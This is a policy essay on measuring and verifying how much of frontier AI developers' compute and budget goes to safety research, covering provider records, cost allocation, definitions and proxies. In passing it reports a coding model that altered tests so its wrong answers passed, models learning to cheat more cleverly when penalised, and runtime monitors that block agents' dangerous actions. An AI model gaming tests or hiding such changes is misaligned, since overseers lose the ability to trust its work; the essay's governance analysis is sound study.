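The company that runs the machines has better evidence than an electricity meter provides. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering law. Providers would keep records of their customers' use, verify some of what customers report, and in some cases refuse service to those who break the rules. The paper's case study is the US Executive Order 14110, which was to make providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

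A provider has at least billing records and basic technical data about how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues conclude that these are probably enough to measure how much compute a customer's workload used and to identify its type, such as large-scale training or inference, without access to the customer's code or data. The provider can tell these two types apart because a large training run typically keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in sync for days or weeks, while inference load rises and falls with user demand over the day.

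More detailed facts are out of reach by this route. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot verify what type of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular evaluation of a model, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The purpose of a job is at least as hard to see. A few examples show how little the visible type reveals about it:

| Job | Type visible to the provider | Use in the accounts |
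|---|---|---|
| Answering paying customers | Inference | External inference |
| Searching a model's answers for signs of deception | Inference | Safety research |
| Generating practice problems for the next model | Inference | Capability research |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Training | Safety research |
| Training a model to write better code | Training | Capability research |

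Providers' records would therefore be most useful for checking the total, and could partly support a claim about external inference. If a developer says that 70 percent of its compute serves customers, and its providers classify 60 percent of it as training, the claim is false. If the providers classify 75 percent as inference, the claim may be true, or the developer may be using much of that inference for research. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear since 2024. In reinforcement learning, which now takes a large part of many developers' training compute, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it happens during training.

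Heim and colleagues list evasion as an unsolved problem. A developer that knew how providers classify workloads could break up a training run or add traffic to disguise it. They also point out that many leading developers run their own data centres or have close ties to a provider. Their scheme would cover computing that a company supplies to itself, so that no company could avoid the rules by calling its use internal. But a company reporting on its own machines is not an independent source, so the regulator would again have to rely on inventories, power use and the developer's own logs. For the longer term, Heim and colleagues suggest "confidential computing", in which protected hardware would let a customer prove a specific fact about a job without revealing the rest. That needs more research, as do the chip-level logs that others have proposed.

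### What Anthropic's accounts show

Checking a share of a budget requires financial accounts, and Anthropic's S-1 is the most detailed set that a frontier developer has published. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), citing the amended filing of November 2, reports $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Compute and infrastructure made up somewhat more than half of operating expenses in both periods.

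The filing divides that compute only coarsely. Tom's Hardware combined the published figures with its own estimate for free users, which gives the following for the first half of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
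| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The customers' figure is a maximum because it is the entire cost of revenue, which presumably includes some expenses other than compute. Safety research isn't listed separately. The last row includes it along with capability research and the staff's everyday use of Claude, so the accounts can't be used to check Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for its sample week.

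Anthropic also hasn't published a method that an auditor could use to calculate the safety share. It does not disclose how it splits its single pool of compute between training, research and serving. According to CNN Chile, the company assigns capacity wherever it is most productive. The division between uses therefore comes from internal calculations, and no contract or invoice corresponds to any single use.

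Research and development's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell between 2024 and 2025, according to outside estimates from Epoch AI that Gan cites. At Anthropic the comparable share seems to have risen, from at least 52 percent in early 2025 to at least 66 percent a year later. The companies may have moved in opposite directions, but Epoch AI works from press reports and partial disclosures, and the treatment of free users could account for part of the difference, since OpenAI has far more of them. The percentages aren't comparable if one analyst counts free use as research and another counts it as serving customers.

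OpenAI's 2023 pledge left unclear when compute counts as "secured". The S-1 also provides one possible standard, since Anthropic recognises the expense as the compute becomes available to it. By that standard, its compute for the first nine months of 2026 cost $18.8 billion, and a fifth of that would be about $3.8 billion. Anthropic had also signed purchase and lease commitments of around $895 billion, almost all of them for compute and infrastructure. A fifth of that would be $179 billion, spread over many years. A pledge of "20 percent of the compute we've secured" could mean either sum.

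### Dividing shared costs

When several uses share one pool of chips, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the cost. For example, a pool of 10,000 chips might cost $100 million a month. Customers use 3,000 chips on average but 6,000 at the busiest hour, and research uses the rest, on average 7,000. Safety research uses 700 of those. If the company divides the cost by average use, safety's share is $7 million, or 7 percent. The company could instead assign the cost of 6,000 chips to customers, arguing that it needs that many to serve them at the busiest hour. Research would then bear only $40 million, and safety's tenth of that would be $4 million, or 4 percent of the total. Accountants could defend both methods, so the law should name one and forbid companies to change it without permission.

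Compute prices also vary by contract. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion of it was for short-term capacity, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements, without saying by how much. If the price per hour was double, the short-term chips made up half of the spending but a third of the hours. Under a minimum set in dollars, a developer could raise its safety share by assigning safety jobs to the expensive chips on paper, without changing where any job runs. Charging all uses the same average price for each type of chip would remove that option.

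Few developers can tell from payroll alone how much of a researcher's time went to safety, since the same person may design a training method and later test it for dangerous behaviour. Companies that claim research tax credits already estimate how staff divide their time from timesheets or managers' judgements, but neither source is very reliable. Stock can also be worth more than salary at a company whose valuation is rising fast, and the proportion of the budget that goes to safety would then depend partly on when the safety researchers joined.

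Overhead, such as offices, lawyers and security, must also be divided between safety and other work. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on direct research costs, including $100 million for safety, and another $300 million on overhead. Safety research has 15 percent of the staff. If overhead is allocated by direct costs, safety receives $30 million of it and its share of total spending stays at 10 percent. If overhead is allocated by headcount, safety receives $45 million and its share rises to 11.2 percent, even though the developer does no additional research. A legislator could exclude overhead from both safety spending and total spending, but this would ignore some real costs, such as the secure facilities that certain safety experiments require.

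Gifts are easier to inflate than any of these. A developer might give outside safety researchers credits to use its models and value them at the list price. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, credits with a list price of $100 million would cost the company about $15 million, and less if the recipients let some of them expire. A rule should count credits at cost, and only once someone has used them. A law that counted donations of money would also have to specify which recipients qualify, and whether a charge counts before any money has reached them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme, equal to a fifth of that quarter's compute bill.

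Double counting can happen at many of these points. If an outside group spends a developer's credits, the same computing may be counted once as a donation and again as inference for a safety project. A company that buys chips could count the purchase price in one year and the depreciation in the next three. The usual remedy is to give every job, invoice and donation one identifier, which can appear only once in the numerator and once in the total. Regulated companies would also report the identifiers of anything they share.

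Once both ledgers are complete, an auditor can check them against each other by dividing spending by hours. Suppose a developer reports that safety research accounted for 20 percent of its weighted accelerator-hours and 30 percent of its compute spending. Safety research would then have cost about 1.7 times as much per hour as the developer's other work. The safety jobs may have run on more expensive short-term capacity, in which case the scheduler log will show that they ran on those chips and the supplier's contract will show the price. If the log shows that they ran on ordinary chips, the developer has charged other projects' costs to safety.

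## Telling safety research from capability research

Even if both ledgers balance and the auditor has traced every chip, the auditor may not be able to tell from the records whether a job was safety or capability research. Suppose a job used 30,720 accelerator-hours (512 chips for 60 hours) to retrain a coding model that sometimes altered the tests when it couldn't solve a programming task, so that its wrong answer passed. The job could count as safety research, because safety researchers have long worried about models that deceive the people who check their work, but it could also count as capability research, because a coding model that doesn't fake its test results is worth more to customers.

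Better records would help only in part. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log the owner, code and datasets of every research job. An auditor could use those logs to reconstruct what a job did, but she would still have to decide what it was for, and the same job can serve both safety and capabilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety.

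### Four disputed kinds of work

Interpretability researchers study the computations between a model's input and output to work out how it reaches an answer. Many of them argue that observing a model's behaviour is not enough, because a deceptive model could behave well under test. Understanding the computations should also make a model easier to predict and steer, but the same knowledge helps engineers train better models. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, whose main aims include monitoring and debugging training runs. Debugging could serve safety by revealing that a model is learning to deceive, or capability by revealing that it is learning too slowly.

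Runtime monitoring means checking a model while it works, usually with a second model that reads its outputs or actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic monitors more than 30,000 AI agents that do research and engineering inside the company. In a sample of over a billion decisions, the monitors blocked about one in 47,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Stopping an agent before it does harm is safety work on almost any view, but it's less clearly research, since a monitor uses compute every hour whether or not anyone learns from it. Some of the monitored agents presumably help make Claude more capable, and a company that couldn't monitor its agents might have to run fewer of them.

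Monitoring compute also grows with the work being monitored. If every job at a company carried the 20 percent monitoring overhead that OpenAI reported, monitoring would make up almost 17 percent of the company's compute. A rule that counted monitoring as safety compute would let the company meet a 15 percent floor without employing any safety researchers, and each new capability run would add to the company's safety total.

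To train a model on human feedback, a developer pays people to compare the model's answers, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and adjusts the first until the second rates its answers highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count this among the methods of reducing harm, and developers use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it also turns a program that continues text into an assistant that people will pay for. The safety researcher Paul Christiano co-invented the method. Introducing Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible". Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, retraining the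 coding model might only have taught it to hide its changes to the tests.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. They are a form of risk evaluation, which makes up much of AI safety research according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). There is a strong case for counting them as safety research, because a developer can't choose safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do. But measuring the most a model can do requires getting its best performance with better prompts, tools or extra training, any of which might also improve a product. A high score on a test of AI research, for example, is both a safety concern and a sign of progress in capabilities. Large developers would also probably run many of these tests anyway to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, so a mandated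 share that included them might lead to little new work.

### One ledger, three shares

This example uses 1,000 accelerator-hours from a hypothetical developer's ledger. Most of them went to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. The columns show the hours that count as safety research under three definitions.

| Work | Hours | Interpretability only | Monitoring as well | Human-feedback training as well |
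|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Runtime monitoring | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Human-feedback training | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pretraining | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety share | | 4% | 10% | 20% |

If the floor is 10 percent, the developer falls 60 hours short under the narrowest definition and would have to more than double its interpretability research to comply. It meets the floor exactly under the middle definition. Under the broadest, it could move all its interpretability and monitoring hours to pretraining and still comply.

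An auditor could also try to split the human-feedback training. If a quarter of the comparisons concerned dangerous requests, she might credit 25 of the 100 hours to safety, for a share of 12.5 percent. But someone would have to sort the comparisons, and the split would be somewhat artificial because the training adjusts one model for both purposes at once.

Press reports of the same Anthropic post show how easily the label for safety work can change from one account to another. Infobae describes the 6 percent from the sample week as covering work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Ghaffary gives a range of 6 to 12 percent, depending on the type of research, and calls the work "safety monitoring". Someone who read only Ghaffary's article might conclude that Anthropic spent the compute on watching its agents, while someone who read only Infobae's might think it went to research.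 "Alignment" could also include most training on human feedback.

Dean and Larsen avoid some of this ambiguity in their example of what a company might disclose. They list 4 percent of compute for safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, and another 4 percent for research with minimal effects on capability. If all of that research concerned safety, the safety share would be 4 percent without the classifiers and 8 percent with them. A law could require companies to report each disputed kind of work separately, so that anyone could recalculate the share under another definition. A binding minimum share would still need a single definition.

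### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest legal definition of safety research is a closed list of activities. If its terms are narrow, two auditors will usually apply the list the same way. But companies would tend to do the cheapest work on the list and describe other projects using its wording. The list would also become outdated. One written before companies ran AI agents would have left out agent monitoring, and a researcher with a new idea would have to wait for the regulator to add it.

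Another approach is to classify research by its stated intent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research as research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They wanted to describe an academic field, and deliberately made the definition broad enough to include work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophes. As a compliance test, it would be easy to satisfy, because a company could count its ordinary privacy engineering or add a sentence about safety to a project description. One definition they quote, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes making AI systems work "safely and reliably", which could cover reliability work that customers already pay for.

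An auditor could look for evidence of intent that is harder to produce afterwards, such as a proposal dated before the job ran or the measure managers used to judge the results. If managers would have cancelled the coding project had the model not solved more tasks, they were treating it as capability research.

A rule could instead count everything the safety team runs, which an auditor could check against a staff list and project codes. But companies could then move engineers to the safety team or give it capability work. The rule would also miss safety work elsewhere in the company, which OpenAI said its 20 percent pledge had always covered. And it would be a poor guide to whether the work ends up advancing capabilities, since a safety researcher helped invent human-feedback training.

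The remaining option is to classify work by its expected effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers who claim to improve safety measure whether their method also raises general capability, using indicators such as image-recognition accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with both capability and training compute, so a developer can report progress on them just by training a larger model. The paper therefore defines AI safety as a set of research goals that experiments can separate from general gains in capability.

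One test would count a method that halves the number of successful attacks on a model as safety research if the model's general test scores stay the same, but not if the attacks fail only because the model has become better at everything. This seems to measure the right thing, but it depends on results, and a quarterly report also has to classify jobs that failed or haven't finished. A company could choose general tests that don't show the improvement, or delay using a useful finding until after the audit. It would also have a reason to avoid safety research that improves its products, even though it may be most likely to use that research.

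A workable law would probably combine these approaches, with a short list, a project description filed in advance, and tests of effect for the largest jobs. It would also need a rule for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count these cases as capability work. They don't believe a perfect line between safety and capability work exists. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even if those experts disagree about how much an activity advances capability. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet that standard, so they start there and make exceptions. They would drop the exception for "narrow safety activities" if it proved too hard to judge. Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capability as capability work, even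 if it also improves safety.

A rule this strict, applied to the 1,000 hours, would exclude the human-feedback training. It would also exclude the interpretability research if that helped engineers debug their models. With both excluded, the safety share would be 6 percent, all of it monitoring, or zero if monitoring doesn't count as research. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for limiting capability work, which is their purpose, but it works less well for a safety floor. If the developer records 40 hours of pretraining as interpretability, pretraining's share falls only from 80 to 76 percent, while interpretability's doubles from 4 to 8.

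How much a strict rule would hinder safety research depends on how closely progress in safety and capability are connected. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, describes the view that researchers can do much of the important safety work with theory or old models such as GPT-2, and that capability research contributes little to it. If that is true, companies could fill a strict quota with research that is clearly not capability work. But if the two advance together, a strict rule would exclude some of the most useful safety research.

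### Enforcement by publication

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to be bad at distinguishing safety research from capability research, and proposes a rule that would seldom require them to do so. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that it used the required compute for work whose code and results it published, without having to classify each job. A company that used the compute for capability research would have to share the gains with its rivals.

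The incentive is weaker than this suggests, because the floor requires the company to spend the compute anyway, so it can't save money by choosing safety research. Published capability research may still make its own models better or cheaper to run, especially if it has more chips than its rivals or can use a finding for some weeks before publishing it. Publication mainly removes the company's lead over rivals, though in a close race that lead is probably most of what capability research is worth. A commenter on LessWrong's *How much of AI labs research is safety* says frontier developers rarely share research that improves their best models. This is one person's impression, but if it is correct, companies would be reluctant to do such research on compute whose results they had to publish.

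Publication would also let many more people check the work. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this argument for opening all AI research to outsiders. The AI Futures Project proposes that degree of openness in a separate plan for a deal between the United States and China. Outsiders could look at whether a company was complying, and the rules would not have to cover every edge case. Researchers at competing companies would be the best critics, because they have the expertise and a motive to object. But opening everything would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The blog's author expects a more limited system built on outside auditors. For domestic regulation, the AI Futures Project also asks for less, with only the safety compute open.

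The rule would take effect in stages, starting with a floor of around 5 percent. By default, companies would publish all code and the results of every job, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and be instructed to make sure that any capability progress was published. Once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, the floor would rise to perhaps 25 percent.

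The group admits that publication could make the safety work less relevant. A company might keep its latest production code and algorithms out of the experiments because publication would reveal them. Its safety researchers would then, for example, test a monitor on an older model without knowing whether it would work on the newest one. Allowing exceptions reduces this problem but brings back part of the original one, because the auditor has to judge whether the code a researcher asks to withhold contains a capability advance, though she doesn't have to judge the rest.

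Some safety work is also poorly suited to publication because it could help people cause harm. A full record of a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons might contain that help, and the code of a misuse monitor could show attackers how to avoid it. An exception for model architecture covers neither case, so the law would need further exceptions for hazardous results and for safeguards in use. The auditor would then have to examine much of the evaluation and monitoring compute in private, as she would have without the publication rule.

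### Auditors who judge purpose

The AI Futures Project considers one alternative about as good as publishing safety research. The company would keep the research private, and outside auditors would verify that the compute was used for safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability insights from the research into its frontier models, and the regulator would adjust the floor on safety compute based on that estimate.

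Under this arrangement, safety researchers could work on the newest models with production code. But the auditor would have to make the distinction that publication was meant to avoid. Estimating future gains might be even harder. In 2017, Christiano and his colleagues published an early version of the human-feedback training later used in ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. An auditor who reviewed the original experiments would have had to foresee a commercial use five years away.

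Adjusting the floor also affects what companies are rewarded for. If the regulator lowers it when safety research produces large capability gains, a company that gets such gains has to do less safety research afterwards. Raising it would require more of the work that produced the gains. The regulator could instead deduct the estimated gain from the company's credit. If 25 units of safety compute advanced capability as much as 5 units of capability research would have, the company would get credit for 20. The company would then have a reason to hide the gains, so this would work only if the auditor could find them without the company's help.

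The AI Futures Project has since suggested a more modest first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to different uses, such as AI research, safety research and external inference, and that outside auditors verify the reports. The proposal sets no minimum share for safety research, but someone still has to distinguish it from other uses.

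Dean and Larsen would have the company classify its projects using both staff and AI, which adds the AI's errors to those of the staff. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not advancing capability, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Rivals could challenge a doubtful project without seeing its code, although a description is much easier to slant than code. Dean and Larsen warn that a company can misclassify capability work without deliberately lying, so they also want each report to include an explicit statement that the company has not misclassified any. They recommend moving these reports as soon as possible to a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

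## What companies report and what outsiders can infer

No frontier developer appears to publish anything as detailed as the fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen propose. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July 2026. Outsiders who don't want to rely on this self-reported figure can use proxies, such as counts of papers or staff, which are easier to observe than the share itself.

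### Anthropic's 6 percent

The week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it treated compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took another 10 percent of research compute that week, a company that counted it as safety would have reported 16 percent instead of 6 for the same jobs. But Anthropic's rule seems looser than the one Dean and Larsen propose, which classifies a job as capability work if it improves capability at all. Anthropic may have counted jobs as safety work if they mainly served safety but also improved the model a little. Without those jobs, the share would be below 6 percent.

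Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but press accounts disagree about what it measures. Soni, Infobae and BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI carried out itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research took 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. The first reading is more likely, since three outlets agree on it. It also implies that AI-driven research took at most about half of the research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would by itself exceed safety's overall share of 6 percent. On EconoTimes' reading, outsiders don't know how much of the AI-driven research was for safety.

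Outsiders can roughly estimate the dollar value of the 6 percent. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's S-1 that at least $5.9 billion of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and 6 percent of that is about $355 million. The true amount could be quite different, because the $5.9 billion includes the staff's everyday use of Claude and the sample week came after the half-year ended.

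A single week can also mislead if the amount of safety research varies over the quarter. Suppose safety takes 3 percent of research compute in ten weeks of a quarter and 16 percent in the other three. The average is 6 percent, but a one-week sample shows either 3 or 16. If the company chooses the week, it can choose one with 16 percent. A regulator relying on samples should draw several weeks at random after the quarter ends, when the company can no longer move jobs into them.

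Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to BusinessToday. A company could therefore devote a low share of its compute to safety and still employ many safety researchers. Anthropic also argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is fair for total compute, which leaves records such as invoices and power readings. The safety share is harder to verify because it also depends on how the company labels its jobs.

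Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measurements, but it acknowledges that no standard method exists. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a safety share of their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sends them a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index. A questionnaire could ask for the share directly, but a company that did not answer would risk only a worse grade.

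Outside estimates of total compute are more advanced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research and development and for inference. Because some of these developers mainly rent their chips, the institute estimates what each one uses rather than what it owns. Such estimates could expose a developer that understated its research compute to make its safety share look larger. But the research figure includes safety research, and only the developer can say how much of the total that is.

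### What gives a self-report legal force

Anthropic published its estimate voluntarily, but general laws against deceiving customers and investors still apply to a false figure in a company's post. California's SB 53 goes further by forbidding a large developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its published safety framework. It also forbids any frontier developer to make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

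Whether the law covers a company's claim about its safety share depends on where the company makes it. If a company published a false figure in a post, California's attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty, would have to argue that the figure concerned the management of catastrophic risk. The company could reply that its safety total also included work on more ordinary harms. But if the company's framework promised 6 percent of research compute each quarter, a false claim to have met the target would be a statement about compliance with the framework, which the law covers. Missing the target would also be a violation, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

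Dean and Larsen recommend that companies start by putting their compute disclosures in the SB 53 framework. In each disclosure, the company would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They expect the duty to prompt a good deal of internal checking, since the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. They also warn that executives may lie anyway, and that staff may conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

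SB 53's exemption for good faith weakens the law most where the accounting is most doubtful. A developer could defend counting the retraining of its coding model as safety research as a reasonable judgement, but it would find it much harder to claim good faith if it left an entire data centre out of its total. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with one percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, which is $99 million. And since SB 53 doesn't require a framework to include a share, a company could revise its framework to remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

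Companies face greater liability for financial filings, because investors can sue over false statements that matter to the value of their stock. The share of compute or budget that a company uses for safety might not matter to that value by itself, but it would if a law set a minimum share and a large penalty for missing it.

### What an outside reader can test

A company could also support its figures with a staff survey, for example by asking researchers how much of their time goes to safety. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how far an outsider can test such evidence. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to support its argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised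 the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also cited its earlier research on how poorly people judge how AI affects their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them by 19 percent.

A reader could make most of these criticisms from a published description of the survey. METR, which had received unpublished material from Anthropic, also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Finding this almost certainly required seeing the individual responses. A single answer can matter in a small survey, since each of 20 answers is worth 5 percentage points. If the company picked the 20 people at random and none said yes, the true share among all staff could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

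METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key domains and nobody had publicly reported that it had. Outsiders with access to a model can test what it can do, but they have no comparable way to check a safety share, because only the company and its suppliers have records of how compute was divided.

More access produces better evidence, though not always agreement. According to the website Globaia, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's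 acceleration*, disputes the second estimate. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. After accounting for this, he puts AI's own contribution at less than half. A safety share is easier to establish than the cause of a speedup, because it requires only a count and a classification. But the dispute is a reason to publish research compute along with the share, since outsiders need both to judge how much AI progress the safety work has to contend with.

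### Counting publications

Outsiders can count a company's published research without inside access. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, published in January 2026, used 59 OpenAI blog posts dating back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model, Gemini-Flash-3, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

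The safety share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic in what the author calls a "very robust downwards trend". This contradicts the companies' reputations, since people who work on AI safety generally rank Anthropic first. But the author says the study accurately measures something with a dubious connection to the quantity of interest, and several problems support this view.

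The samples are small. If Anthropic's 86 posts were spread evenly over five years, there would be about 17 a year. A safety share of 50 percent among 17 posts has a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 20 points either way. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, the margin would be more than 30 points. Fitting a curve reduces this noise by using data from neighbouring years, but according to the LessWrong version of the study, the companies' intervals still overlap or almost overlap. Rounding also adds error. Ten titles that each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety should count as four safety papers, but they count as none when each probability is rounded.

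The choice of website may matter more. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed, and the author agreed that a second version should include it. Suppose a company puts 20 posts on its main site, 8 of them about safety, and another 12 safety posts elsewhere. Safety posts make up 40 percent of the main site but 62.5 percent of the total. A company that gradually moved its safety posts to a separate blog would therefore appear to be losing interest in safety. The author suggests that Anthropic's share may also have fallen because the staff behind products such as Claude Code have become more vocal.

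Another commenter noted that DeepMind does much more scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models than its rivals do, and that it can publish this work freely. The extra papers lower DeepMind's safety share but don't show how it divides its work on frontier models. The author also warns that listing a paper on an index is not equivalent to putting a post on the front page of a company's website.

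Better sampling would fix some of this. The author suggests using preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and weighting them by the number of authors. But a paper would still count the same whether its experiments used ten chips or ten thousand. If frontier developers rarely publish their best capability research, as one commenter believes, the share mostly reflects what they keep secret. Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, nearly everything a company published might be safety work, whether the floor was 5 percent or 25 percent.

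Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory reported in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research published across the whole field between 2017 and 2022. Most of those papers came from people who never worked for a frontier developer, so the count is useful history but can't be used to check on any company.

### Headcount, time and grants

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its consequences. Several could help estimate how a company divides its resources, including the number of researchers on each team. Personnel departments already keep these records, and outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn.

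Headcount, as a proxy for a safety share, has the same weaknesses as any rule that counts everything a safety team does as safety work. It also leaves out how much compute each researcher gets. For example, a headcount of OpenAI's Superalignment team would have included researchers who were waiting for chips.

Another metric tracks researchers' time. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, which would be more reliable than asking people to remember their week. They acknowledge that staff may object on privacy grounds and that the software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. The activities they list include writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI-generated work, which safety and capability researchers both do. To measure the share of time spent on safety, the software would also have to identify the project,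 which raises the boundary problem again.

Chan and colleagues would report both the median and the mean, which differ greatly for a safety share. In a group of five researchers where one works only on safety and the others never do, the mean share of time spent on safety is 20 percent and the median is zero. A rule based on time spent would need the mean, preferably weighted by each person's hours.

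Grants are the easiest proxy to check, because recipients can confirm what they received, but they are the least informative about work inside the company. In December 2023, OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for outside research on controlling very capable AI, while its own Superalignment team was short of compute. For comparison, $10 million is about 0.03 percent of the $34 billion in costs that OpenAI recorded for 2025.

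### Compute shares and budget shares

Two of the other metrics concern resources. One is the distribution of compute across research activities, which is close to what a compute floor would require companies to report. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for companies to track, although they note that someone still has to develop systems for classifying compute use. The other is the capital share, the percentage of AI research spending that goes to compute. They propose it as a sign of automation, because a company that replaces researchers with AI spends less on salaries and more on compute.

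The capital share also links a compute share to a budget share:

b = k × c + (1 − k) × h

Here b is safety's share of the research budget, and k is the capital share, the fraction of that budget spent on compute. Safety's share of compute spending is c, and its share of everything else, mainly salaries, is h. Suppose a developer gives safety 6 percent of its compute spending and 15 percent of the rest. If k is 70 percent, safety gets 8.7 percent of the budget. If automation raises k to 90 percent while c and h stay the same, safety's share of the budget falls to 6.9 percent. The developer would then be below an 8 percent budget floor, and an outsider who knew only the budget share might wrongly conclude that it had cut its safety team.

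Much of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and potentially publish only industry totals. Those totals would help a government follow automation, but the public could not use them to tell whether any one company met a required minimum. If two developers with equal compute put 18 and 2 percent of it into safety, their combined share is 10 percent. The regulator would still need each company's figure to enforce the rule.

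### When the proxies rise and the share falls

Every proxy can improve while safety's share of compute falls, as in this invented case:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, in units | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Safety compute, in units | 100 | 160 |
| **Safety share of compute** | **10%** | **4%** |
| Researchers | 400 | 500 |
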